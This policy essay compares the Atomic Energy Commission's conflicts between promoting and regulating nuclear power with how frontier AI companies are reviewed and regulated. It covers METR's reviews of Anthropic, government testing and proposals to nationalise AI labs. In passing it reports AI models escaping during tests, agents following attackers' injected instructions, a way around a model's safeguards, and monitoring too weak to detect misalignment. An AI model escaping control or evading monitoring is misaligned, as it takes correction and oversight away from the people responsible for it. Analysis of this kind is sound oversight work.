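In the 1960s the Los Angeles power department wanted to build a reactor in a canyon at Malibu. The AEC's regulatory staff persuaded the US Geological Survey to call the chance of the ground shifting there "negligible" instead of "very low". An AEC licensing board heard more than 60 witnesses, disagreed, and in July 1966 told the utility to redesign the plant. The staff then asked the AEC's commissioners to overrule the board, even though the utility had accepted the decision. The commissioners refused, and the utility eventually gave up the project.

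The AEC weakened its general rules on earthquakes. In November 1966 the staff proposed banning reactors within about a quarter mile of an active fault zone. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, worried that the draft rules would exclude too many sites. After long talks with his division, the staff dropped the explicit ban on building over an active fault, although other provisions still made such construction very unlikely.

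At Malibu, opponents of the plant could question officials and bring their own geologists to a public hearing. Shaw made his objections inside the agency, where opponents could not answer them. Hardly anyone had objected to a reactor at San Onofre, further down the coast, and Walker also notes that it got its permit with almost no argument, although descriptions of the two sites' earthquake conditions were similar.

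### The accident study that the AEC withheld

In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory gave the AEC a study of the worst accident that might happen at a nuclear power station. Congress wanted the study before deciding whether the government should help insure reactor owners. The study, known as WASH-740, estimated that an accident could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. The AEC published these figures, and Time later wrote that they had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any other argument.

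The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that in 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the AEC for an update. The new results were worse because power reactors had become larger and contained more radioactive material. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts the new maximum at 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage.

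The AEC hoped to show that such an accident was extremely unlikely. In 1957 it had polled experts, who put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, according to the American Nuclear Society. This time it hired Planning Research Corporation to calculate the probability from operating records. The company could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that limit, a country with 1,000 reactors could have up to two a year. The true risk could have been far lower, but reactors had not been operating long enough to prove it.

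In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Joint Committee that the damage might be substantially greater than the 1957 study had estimated. He gave no figures, and the AEC did not publish its new findings. Congress extended the insurance scheme that year. The papers became public in 1973, after a freedom of information request. The campaign group WISE International credits that request to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that criticised reactor safety.

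The AEC had a reasonable objection to publishing the figures by themselves, because the scientists had assumed that nearly every safety barrier would fail, and readers might have mistaken a worst case for a forecast. But the AEC had published a similar worst case in 1957 and explained how unlikely it was. It could have published the new figures in 1965 and explained that such an accident was unlikely but that nobody knew the probability. Instead it waited until 1972 to start a full study of how likely accidents were.

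### The emergency cooling hearings

The new reactors' size also created an engineering problem. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because its radioactive material continues to decay. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel could melt and eventually break through the containment building. By the late 1960s, safety therefore depended heavily on emergency systems that would flood the reactor with water in time.

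In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's Idaho site tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor. Most of the emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. AEC officials replied that the model was too small and simple to represent a real reactor. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules that let utilities rely on computer calculations, and it continued to license plants.

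Critics forced a public hearing, which began on 27 January 1972. It took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Several of the AEC's own experts contradicted the agency when the Union of Concerned Scientists questioned them. Philip Rittenhouse, of Oak Ridge, named about 30 people at the AEC and its laboratories who shared his doubts about the rules. An Idaho manager testified that Shaw's office had restricted what his staff could discuss with outsiders.

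Shaw's division controlled the laboratories' funding for safety research. It was also developing the fast breeder reactor, a new design that makes more plutonium than it consumes, and Shaw gave that project priority. A scientist who found a problem with existing reactors had to take it to the same division, which wanted to finish work on those reactors and move on to the breeder.

The critics won part of their case in December 1973, when the AEC tightened the rules and lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius). The AEC was also partly right. When engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small working reactor in 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. Neither side could have known this in 1972, because nobody had done the experiment.

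Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, took his scientists' doubts seriously. He told the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. According to his memoir, Representative Chet Holifield, a leading member of the Joint Committee, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his job in 1973.

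The AEC had reasons besides safety to want to replace Weinberg as director. He preferred Oak Ridge's molten-salt reactor to Shaw's breeder, and the AEC cancelled the molten-salt project around the same time. He was also a poor match for Shaw, who had worked for the Navy's reactor programme and expected laboratories to follow detailed instructions. Still, the AEC could remove Weinberg even though he worked for a private contractor, Union Carbide. The contractor's independence gave him little protection from an agency that paid all the bills.

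### Radiation risks and the Livermore biologists

In the early 1960s the AEC chose John Gofman, a physician and chemist, to set up a biomedical division at Livermore and study the effects of radiation. In October 1969 he and his colleague Arthur Tamplin argued that the government's radiation limit for the public was much too high. In *Low dose radiation and cancer*, Gofman and Tamplin (1970) urged officials to cut the limit from 0.17 rads a year (a rad measures absorbed radiation) to less than 0.017. By their worst-case estimate, 32,000 more Americans would die of cancer every year if everyone received the full permitted dose.

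The AEC rejected Gofman and Tamplin's claim that its radiation standards were inadequate in *Response to Gofman and Tamplin* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1970). Its best argument was that nuclear power stations exposed the public to only a tiny fraction of the limit, so nobody expected the whole population to receive the full dose. Gofman and Tamplin could reply that, in that case, there was no reason to keep the limit so high.

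According to The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, an account sympathetic to Gofman, the AEC cut funding for 12 of Tamplin's 13 staff and threatened to take away $250,000 that Gofman used for cancer research. Gofman resigned and returned to the University of California at Berkeley. In 1970 John Totter, the AEC's head of biology and medicine, gave advisers another reason for reviewing the division's budget. He said one of the division's main customers, a project to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, was shrinking. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* refers readers to interviews with Gofman and Totter, who disagreed about the dispute for the rest of their lives.

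Gofman was an unusually combative critic. He called licensing a nuclear power station "random premeditated murder", language that would have strained relations with any employer. But his Senate testimony helped prompt a review by the National Academy of Sciences, which concluded in 1972 that the limit was unnecessarily high. The academy estimated that exposing everyone to the full dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. Gofman and Tamplin had probably overestimated the danger about fivefold, but they were right that the limit should fall. The AEC itself had proposed much stricter limits on releases from power stations in 1971.

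### Why Congress split the AEC

By 1973 the AEC had lost the trust of many people outside the industry. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1971 that it was not properly considering the environmental effects of new plants, and the cooling hearings had produced months of bad publicity. That year the AEC's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took reactor safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw left.

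The oil crisis gave Congress another reason to separate reactor licensing from energy research. President Nixon wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy, and an agency that also licensed reactors was a poor choice for that job. Many supporters of nuclear power wanted a separate regulator too, because they hoped that it would issue licences faster and that the public would trust them. Congress made the split in a 1974 law.

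The new regulator kept most of the old staff and many of their habits. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a presidential commission found that the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced some of the regulator's work. The reactor's emergency cooling had started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments and turned it down. Years of argument over the worst possible pipe break had drawn attention away from smaller leaks and confusing control rooms.

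Congress had also left most of the laboratories' own work outside the new regulator's authority. The energy research agency, and later DOE, kept running reactors and weapons plants and judging whether they were safe. The dual mandate survived in the weapons complex after it had ended for commercial nuclear power.

### Sandia's campaign for safer warheads

Sandia designs the electrical parts of US nuclear weapons, including those that keep the weapons from going off by accident. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The crash set off several arming steps in one of them. In 1969, a Sandia safety engineer, Parker Jones, wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 caused no nuclear explosions but scattered plutonium.

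In 1968 the Defense Department set numerical safety goals for new weapons. The chance of an accidental nuclear explosion should be below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in a crash or fire. Sandia set up a safety department separate from the designers, and its engineers developed a better way to protect the firing circuits. They enclosed the circuits in a barrier and added a "strong link", a tough switch that closes only when it receives a unique signal, and a "weak link", a part that fails early in a fire. The weak link's failure disables the weapon before the heat can damage the strong link and let stray electricity through.

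Older weapons did not have this system. Robert Peurifoy, a senior Sandia engineer, wanted the government to modify or retire them. In November 1974 he got a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, to send the AEC a formal letter recommending this. Officials responded mostly with studies. The first bomb with the new system entered service in 1977, but many older weapons stayed on bombers and missiles throughout the 1980s.

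The Air Force and Navy had other priorities. Modifying old weapons took money from new ones, and officers worried that a safety device might stop a weapon from working in a war. A mechanical safety device had already corroded in an early warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, and many of those warheads would probably have failed.

Sandia's engineers had little success until their concerns reached Congress and the press. In spring 1990 the laboratory directors told senators about the dangers of a nuclear missile carried by bombers on alert, and the Washington Post reported on them. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off those bombers in June. The House Armed Services Committee appointed a panel of three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford. In December 1990 they reported that only about half of the stockpile had the modern electrical system, and about a quarter had explosives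 designed not to go off in a fire or crash. New computer simulations had also shown that some warheads were more dangerous in an accident than their designers had thought.

The United States soon retired much of the older stockpile, partly because the Cold War ended. But the W-88 warhead still has the more sensitive type of explosive, which the Navy chose because it is lighter. Sandia's engineers were treated much better than Weinberg or Gofman: they kept their jobs, and their managers passed on their warnings. Change still took 16 years because the engineers could not make the weapons' owner adopt their safer designs.

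### Two weapons laboratories, checking each other

The AEC founded Livermore in 1952 to give Los Alamos a rival. Edward Teller, a physicist who had left Los Alamos, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wanted faster progress on the hydrogen bomb, and the Air Force supported them. The AEC's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, thought a second laboratory would waste scarce talent. They seemed to be right at first, because Livermore's first nuclear test, in 1953, left part of its steel tower standing, and the second test that year also largely failed.

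Livermore later designed many successful warheads, and its scientists could judge Los Alamos's work as few outsiders could. This was especially useful after nuclear testing ended in 1992. Since about 2010, teams at each laboratory have regularly reviewed the warheads the other designed, and their findings feed into the annual stockpile assessment. In 2015 a National Academies committee thought these reviews were generally working well, although the laboratories no longer competed to design complete weapons.

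Competition also led to exaggeration. In the 1980s Livermore was developing an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, to shoot down missiles. Teller sent the White House very optimistic reports. Roy Woodruff, who headed weapons work at Livermore, wrote a correction, but the laboratory's director would not send it. Woodruff resigned his post in 1985 and moved to a much less important one. Physicists at Los Alamos helped show that part of the laser's apparent brightness came from a faulty measuring method. They had clearance to see the data, and Livermore's director could not stop them from criticising it because they did not work for him.

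Los Alamos and Livermore check each other less effectively when they want the same thing. Both depended on nuclear testing, and for decades leaders at both opposed a complete ban on it.

### Outside safety boards

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time experts, advised the AEC on the safety of individual reactors. In June 1956 it wrote that there was not enough evidence to be confident that a breeder reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The AEC kept the letter from the public and granted a construction permit. After Congress found out, it made the committee permanent in 1957 and required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on reactor licences. Part of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission through letters that give its members' collective opinion, and it has held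 many of its meetings in public since 1973.

DOE's own plants had no comparable outside reviewer until 1988. After serious safety problems came to light at several weapons sites, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It has up to five members and its own engineers, some of whom work at the sites. The board can demand information and publish recommendations, each of which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject, but it cannot fine a contractor or close a building.

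The board had long pressed Los Alamos to improve its precautions against accidental chain reactions. In 2011 technicians there put eight plutonium rods close together to photograph them, which could have started a chain reaction. In June 2013 the laboratory's director halted most work in the plutonium building, and some operations did not restart for more than three years. The board could not have ordered the halt, but its published reports made the problem hard for DOE to ignore.

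In 2018 DOE issued an order that restricted the board's access to sites and staff. Congress responded by strengthening the board's legal right to that access. If the board's access had depended on DOE's permission, it would have had no such remedy.

### Who could speak, and who could stop the work?

| Reviewers | Who paid them | Could they publish? | Could they stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven accident team, 1964–65 | AEC | No | No |
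| Cooling experts at Oak Ridge and Idaho | The AEC division that promoted reactors | Mainly through testimony at the hearing | No |
| Gofman and Tamplin | AEC | Yes, at some cost | No |
| AEC licensing boards | AEC | Yes | Yes, by refusing a permit |
| Sandia's safety engineers | AEC, later DOE | No, because the work was secret | No |
| Rival weapons laboratory | DOE | Mostly to cleared officials | No |
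| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Congress | Yes, except for secrets | No |

Only the licensing boards could stop a project. Most of the other successful reviewers had someone outside the project who would listen to them, such as a congressional committee or an energy secretary who had to reply in public. Who paid the reviewers mattered less than who could cut off their pay. The AEC paid both its licensing boards and Gofman, but the board members did not depend on Shaw or Totter for their next grant.

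Congress could also call government scientists to testify, and the AEC could hardly refuse to hold a public hearing on its own rules. An employee of a private reactor manufacturer with the same doubts would have found it harder to make them public.

### AI companies as their own inspectors

A frontier AI company builds a model, tests it for dangerous behaviour and decides whether to release it. It therefore has a double role like the AEC's, with investors and customers in place of the Joint Committee. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend, is low. The report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, which is even less independent than an employee.

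METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, published a review of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

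The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they did not test the models or search the company's records themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but according to Jurkovic and colleagues, it removed nothing and asked only for small changes. The published text is unflattering. Anthropic thus treated its critics better than the AEC treated Brookhaven's accident study. But the reviewers relied on Anthropic's goodwill, which might shrink if the company were in financial trouble.

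An earlier review did change what Anthropic published. In May, METR (2026) found that another part of a previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR updated its opinion to account for them.

METR took on the October review under older terms that gave it less access. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and set conditions for independence, such as owning no shares in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still make them remove some sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

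The first results under the new arrangement appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was harder for outsiders to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

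METR could at least tell readers that the evidence was missing and roughly what it concerned. Readers of Seaborg's letter in 1965 had no such information. Some AI secrets would help a competitor or a hostile state, so an outside reviewer should always have the right to say that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerns.

METR depends less for money on the organization it reviews than the Oak Ridge scientists did. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 model under an unpaid agreement, though Anthropic could review and edit that summary. But a company can still cut off an unpaid reviewer's access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, and that it has too many friends at AI companies. METR itself had disclosed these social ties and said that it shared a research centre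 with some AI company staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison, and he is right about legal power, because a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave.

METR also has no power to stop a training run or a release. Anthropic once promised unilaterally to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Critics complain that it has abandoned this commitment, while Amodei argues that the company needs flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Companies do sometimes hold back voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after the summer's safety incidents (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

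Cotra is mainly concerned that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an auditor has no agreed standard to apply. The AEC had the same problem with emergency cooling before anyone had tested it on a working reactor. Even an independent reviewer in 1972 could not have said whether the systems would work, but could have demanded that test.

The companies might also check each other, as the weapons laboratories do. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, assessed the risk of AI agents going out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A competitor has the skill to find a flaw and a good reason to look for it. It also has a reason to steal ideas, so a company is unlikely to show a competitor an unreleased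 model's training data. The weapons laboratories could share more because they had one owner.

### The government's present role in AI testing

The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude for nuclear weapons risks in 2024. Anthropic could not do this properly alone, because judging whether an answer reveals a weapons secret requires knowing the secrets. The work led to the list of warning signs that Anthropic used to build its filter for dangerous conversations. The NNSA has no product to sell and few reasons to play down a nuclear danger, so its dual mandate is not much of a problem here. It would be one if the agency had to judge an AI system that its own laboratories were building for weapons work.

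The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for a wider range of dangers, including hacking and biological weapons. Companies give it access under voluntary agreements. In 2025 its staff found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. The centre cannot block a release, though the department can restrict technology in other ways, such as through export controls.

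The centre now has a dual mandate too, because the department told it in 2025 to help American AI companies compete as well as test their models. That September it reported that agents using the Chinese company DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as those using leading American models. The finding may well be correct, but it also suited the centre's job of helping American companies. Reporting that an important American model was too dangerous to release would be a much harder test of the centre's independence. The centre's head left in July 2026.

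The White House has encouraged outside checking too. In the Accord on Super Intelligence, companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Because the promise is voluntary, each company can choose its own reviewers, which the operators of DOE's plutonium buildings cannot do.

Some members of Congress want DOE to do more AI testing. The department has the classified computers and weapons experts for it, but it also runs the Genesis Mission and wants AI to succeed. If the Genesis office funded the testers, they would depend on it as the cooling experts depended on Shaw. To be independent, they would need separate funding from Congress and a director whom the head of Genesis could not fire.

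## How do current proposals for a public AI institution fit the record?

Proposals for a public AI institution range from a testing laboratory costing about $130 million a year to the seizure of whole companies. The table compares the main ones. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.

| Proposal | Who would own or run it | Task | Power over companies | Secrecy | Money |
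|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Laboratory | Commerce Department as sponsor, contractor as operator | Test models, support standards and export policy | None | Mostly open | Tens of millions to about $130 million a year |
| Senate bill S. 2938 | DOE | Test frontier models before release | Can demand code, data and weights | Classified tests | No amount in the bill |
| Manhattan Project-like programme | Federal government, through contracts with companies | Acquire AGI before China | Priority for supplies | Undecided | No amount in the recommendation |
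| Allied partnership | United States, allies and companies | Train frontier models | First call on the best chips | Protection against foreign spies | Up to hundreds of billions |
| Nationalisation | Federal government | Run the existing companies | Complete | Undecided | Trillions at market prices |

### A testing laboratory under the Commerce Department

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new FFRDC sponsored by the Commerce Department and run by a university or non-profit. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would judge its work. The staff would mostly study models that companies had already trained. They would measure what the models can do, look for security flaws, and advise on standards and export controls. The federation suggests either a prototype with a few dozen researchers or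 a full laboratory like the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC with about 700 staff.

The legal form suits the job because a contractor can pay more than the civil service. According to the federation, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government staff, and senior researchers earn at least five times that limit. The full laboratory would also be cheap, costing just over a quarter of what the Senate's draft budget would let DOE spend on Genesis in 2027.

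Its list of tasks is a weakness. The same laboratory would look for flaws in American models and help the department sell them abroad, a combination close to the AEC's dual mandate. Federal agencies would also commission its work, so it could drift towards whatever they wanted to buy. The federation acknowledges that other FFRDCs have had this problem, and that people have accused DOE of micromanaging its own.

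The laboratory would have no legal right to examine an unreleased model. It would also take a long time to set up. The department's existing cybersecurity FFRDC took 17 months from the first public notice to contract signing.

### Compulsory testing by the Department of Energy

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make testing compulsory for models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train (S. 2938, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). By Epoch AI's estimates, this would include Grok 4 but not GPT-4.

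DOE would have 90 days to start a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not legally release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day. Classified tests would look for deception, loss of control and threats to infrastructure, among other dangers. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would have to propose options, "including potential nationalization", for dealing with AI that could surpass people and escape their control. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

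The bill would give testers the access that a voluntary laboratory lacks, and its end date would make Congress reconsider the programme. But it does not let DOE block a model that fails, so a developer that has taken part and handed over the required material can release the model whatever the testers found. The minimum fine is also small for a company like Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day.

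The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction. Its paper *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill but identifies another gap. The bill does not require companies to disclose anything before they train a model or start using it internally. The escapes that companies reported in July 2026 happened during tests, so waiting until release can be too late.

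The bill also doesn't make the testers independent of DOE's Genesis office. Classification would protect weapons secrets, but it could also hide an embarrassing result, as the AEC hid Brookhaven's second accident study. If DOE kept copies of every leading company's weights, a single insider might be able to steal them all. Testers could reduce this risk by working on the companies' own computers whenever possible.

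Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Since then, other members of Congress have put forward stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. These proposals fix the main fault in S. 2938. But the Commerce Department also promotes American AI, so the regulator would still need protection from the rest of the department.

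### A new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through long-term contracts and give them the highest priority for supplies. It did not ask for a new government laboratory like Los Alamos.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that the Apollo moon programme is a better model than the Manhattan Project. They write that a secret military project would increase public suspicion and could provoke a race with China, whereas Apollo was civilian and public. They also note that the Manhattan Project had one product, while AGI would have uses throughout the economy. Both historical programmes cost about 0.4 per cent of national income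 a year, which Chessen and Martell put at $100 billion today. That is 12 times the 2026 budget of DOE's Office of Science.

Success would probably be harder to judge in an AGI project than it was at Los Alamos, where the test was whether the bomb exploded. Researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI, so the project's managers could always say they needed another year. In peacetime they would also have to ask Congress for money every year, as the managers of the Superconducting Super Collider did.

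The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed instead that companies do their riskiest training in secure government data centres, possibly under DOE, with no connection to outside networks. Researchers there could deliberately train models to behave badly and study the results. This makes better use of the weapons laboratories' experience with dangerous experiments. But the government would also build models "far more powerful" than companies could yet afford to, so a project meant to make AI safe would also be advancing it.

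In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use their own judgement to rate the risks of a US national project against those of light regulation. They think a national project would make misuse by terrorists less likely but war and lasting authoritarian rule more likely, and would leave a high risk of losing control of AI. They would prefer an international system that could halt AI development.

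### A partnership with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies build frontier AI together. They would order chips in advance, train one model as a pilot and then decide whether to pay for a larger computer. If the pilot succeeded, chipmakers could sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually to no one else, which would give private developers a strong reason to join. The computers would be in the United States, under American security.

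Buying equipment in stages worked fairly well for DOE's exascale computers, and it would let governments stop an AI project before spending hundreds of billions of dollars. The US has had more trouble with foreign partners. DOE counted on Japanese money for the Superconducting Super Collider and never got it, and Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, joined the Manhattan Project on a British clearance.

Allies have reason to be wary too. Britain and Canada contributed scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions in an AI partnership, with allies free to object or leave. An ally that had already paid for the computers might want a firmer guarantee than that.

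### Should the government take over the companies?

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for nationalisation on the grounds that a few untrustworthy owners control a technology that some of their own researchers think could kill everyone. Ackerman also criticises a bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage, describing it as permission to hurt up to 50. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms legal. But it is reasonable to object to a company helping to write the rules for its own products.

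Three days later, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) added that the owners should get no compensation and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies put government orders first. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, and the act's original powers to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that lawyers disagree even about much smaller demands under the act, such as changing the terms on which Anthropic supplies a model. Ackerman's plan would therefore need a new law and would probably still fail in court.

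Other supporters would wait for the companies to get into financial trouble. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that both companies began with promises to serve humanity and then gave in to market incentives. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that any public bailout should bring public ownership. A failing company would be cheaper to buy, but its best researchers might already have left, and the government would have to deal with its debts and spending commitments.

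Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, while officials would have to choose winners in advance. He also expects more reviews, less experimentation and favours for well-connected companies under government control. He would deal with AI's risks through general regulations and broad taxes.

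The laboratories' history only partly supports him. Government laboratories helped develop EUV lithography and start the Human Genome Project, so public ownership does not prevent invention. His warning about politics is more convincing, because support for the Super Collider weakened once DOE had chosen Texas, and members of Congress have protected laboratories in their own states for decades.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier AI company, raises a more practical objection by imagining the government gradually forcing Anthropic to obey. A few senior researchers leave, the remaining teams slow down and investors lose confidence. The government rescues the company and imposes clearances and reporting rules, but by then the company is no longer at the frontier. This is a thought experiment, but much of a company's skill does depend on people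 who can resign. Los Alamos also lost many of its leading scientists after the war and recovered, but no American competitor was trying to hire its staff to build better bombs.

The closest nuclear precedent for nationalisation is the monopoly that Congress created in 1946, when it gave the government ownership of all fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it. In 1954 Congress let companies build reactors because it wanted private investment in nuclear power, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel. Weapons stayed under state control because the government was the only customer. AI companies already have private investors and customers, so nationalising them would be much harder.

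A government that owned a large stake in an AI company would make money from a model's release while also deciding whether the model was safe. Even the AEC did not have this financial conflict, because it held no shares in the reactors it licensed. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of each large AI company, and officials in the Trump administration have discussed shares or profit-sharing with some of them. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, has warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026).

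### Control without ownership

The government is more likely to gain control of AI companies gradually than to replace them with a state laboratory. It can use powers that it already has, or thinks it has, while investors keep paying for the computers. Belfield thinks full nationalisation is very unlikely because of its cost, the legal challenges it would face and the government's lack of recent experience with it. Officials influenced the companies in several ways in 2026:

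- In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- On 2 June, President Trump signed an order for a secret test of models' hacking skills and a voluntary review before release, according to Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.
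- On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, a ban that Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.
- On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to users whom the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).
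- By December, a White House task force had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors.

The June order says it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order nevertheless sets up the kind of test that a licensing system would need. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

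These measures controlled who could use finished models. They did not let officials decide what the companies trained or how, and Anthropic's models were available again within three weeks. The measures are therefore good evidence that the government can control releases without owning a company, but weak evidence that it will go on to control research.

They also show why officials need better tests. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June ban arbitrary because it apparently followed one Amazon report of a way around the model's safeguards, with no formal testing. The ban's legal basis was also doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that in May 2025 the administration had cancelled the rule that would have put model weights on the export-control list.

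In the 1990s, security at the weapons laboratories suffered because so many offices shared responsibility for it. AI companies now deal with the Pentagon, the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and the White House. Outsiders cannot check whether an unpublished framework treats every company the same way. A public testing laboratory could give all these offices the same evidence before they act.

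### Safety features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development. The report suggests ways to make such a project less dangerous if it happens. DOE and the AEC had or tried several of them:

| Safety feature | How it would work | What the laboratories had |
|---|---|---|
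| Protected dissent | A panel outside the critic's chain of command decides technical disputes | Tried: DOE has a formal process today, but the AEC's critics lost money or jobs |
| Pause rules | Any technical worker can stop a training run, and longer pauses need senior approval | Had in part: workers can stop imminently dangerous tasks, and directors have halted whole buildings |
| Board with binding authority | Technical experts must approve major training runs and wider access for a model | Lacked for their own work: the nuclear safety board can only recommend |
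| Independent audit | A specialist inspector checks safety, and a separate team estimates the risk | Had in part: auditors were good at finding management faults, but often lacked technical expertise |
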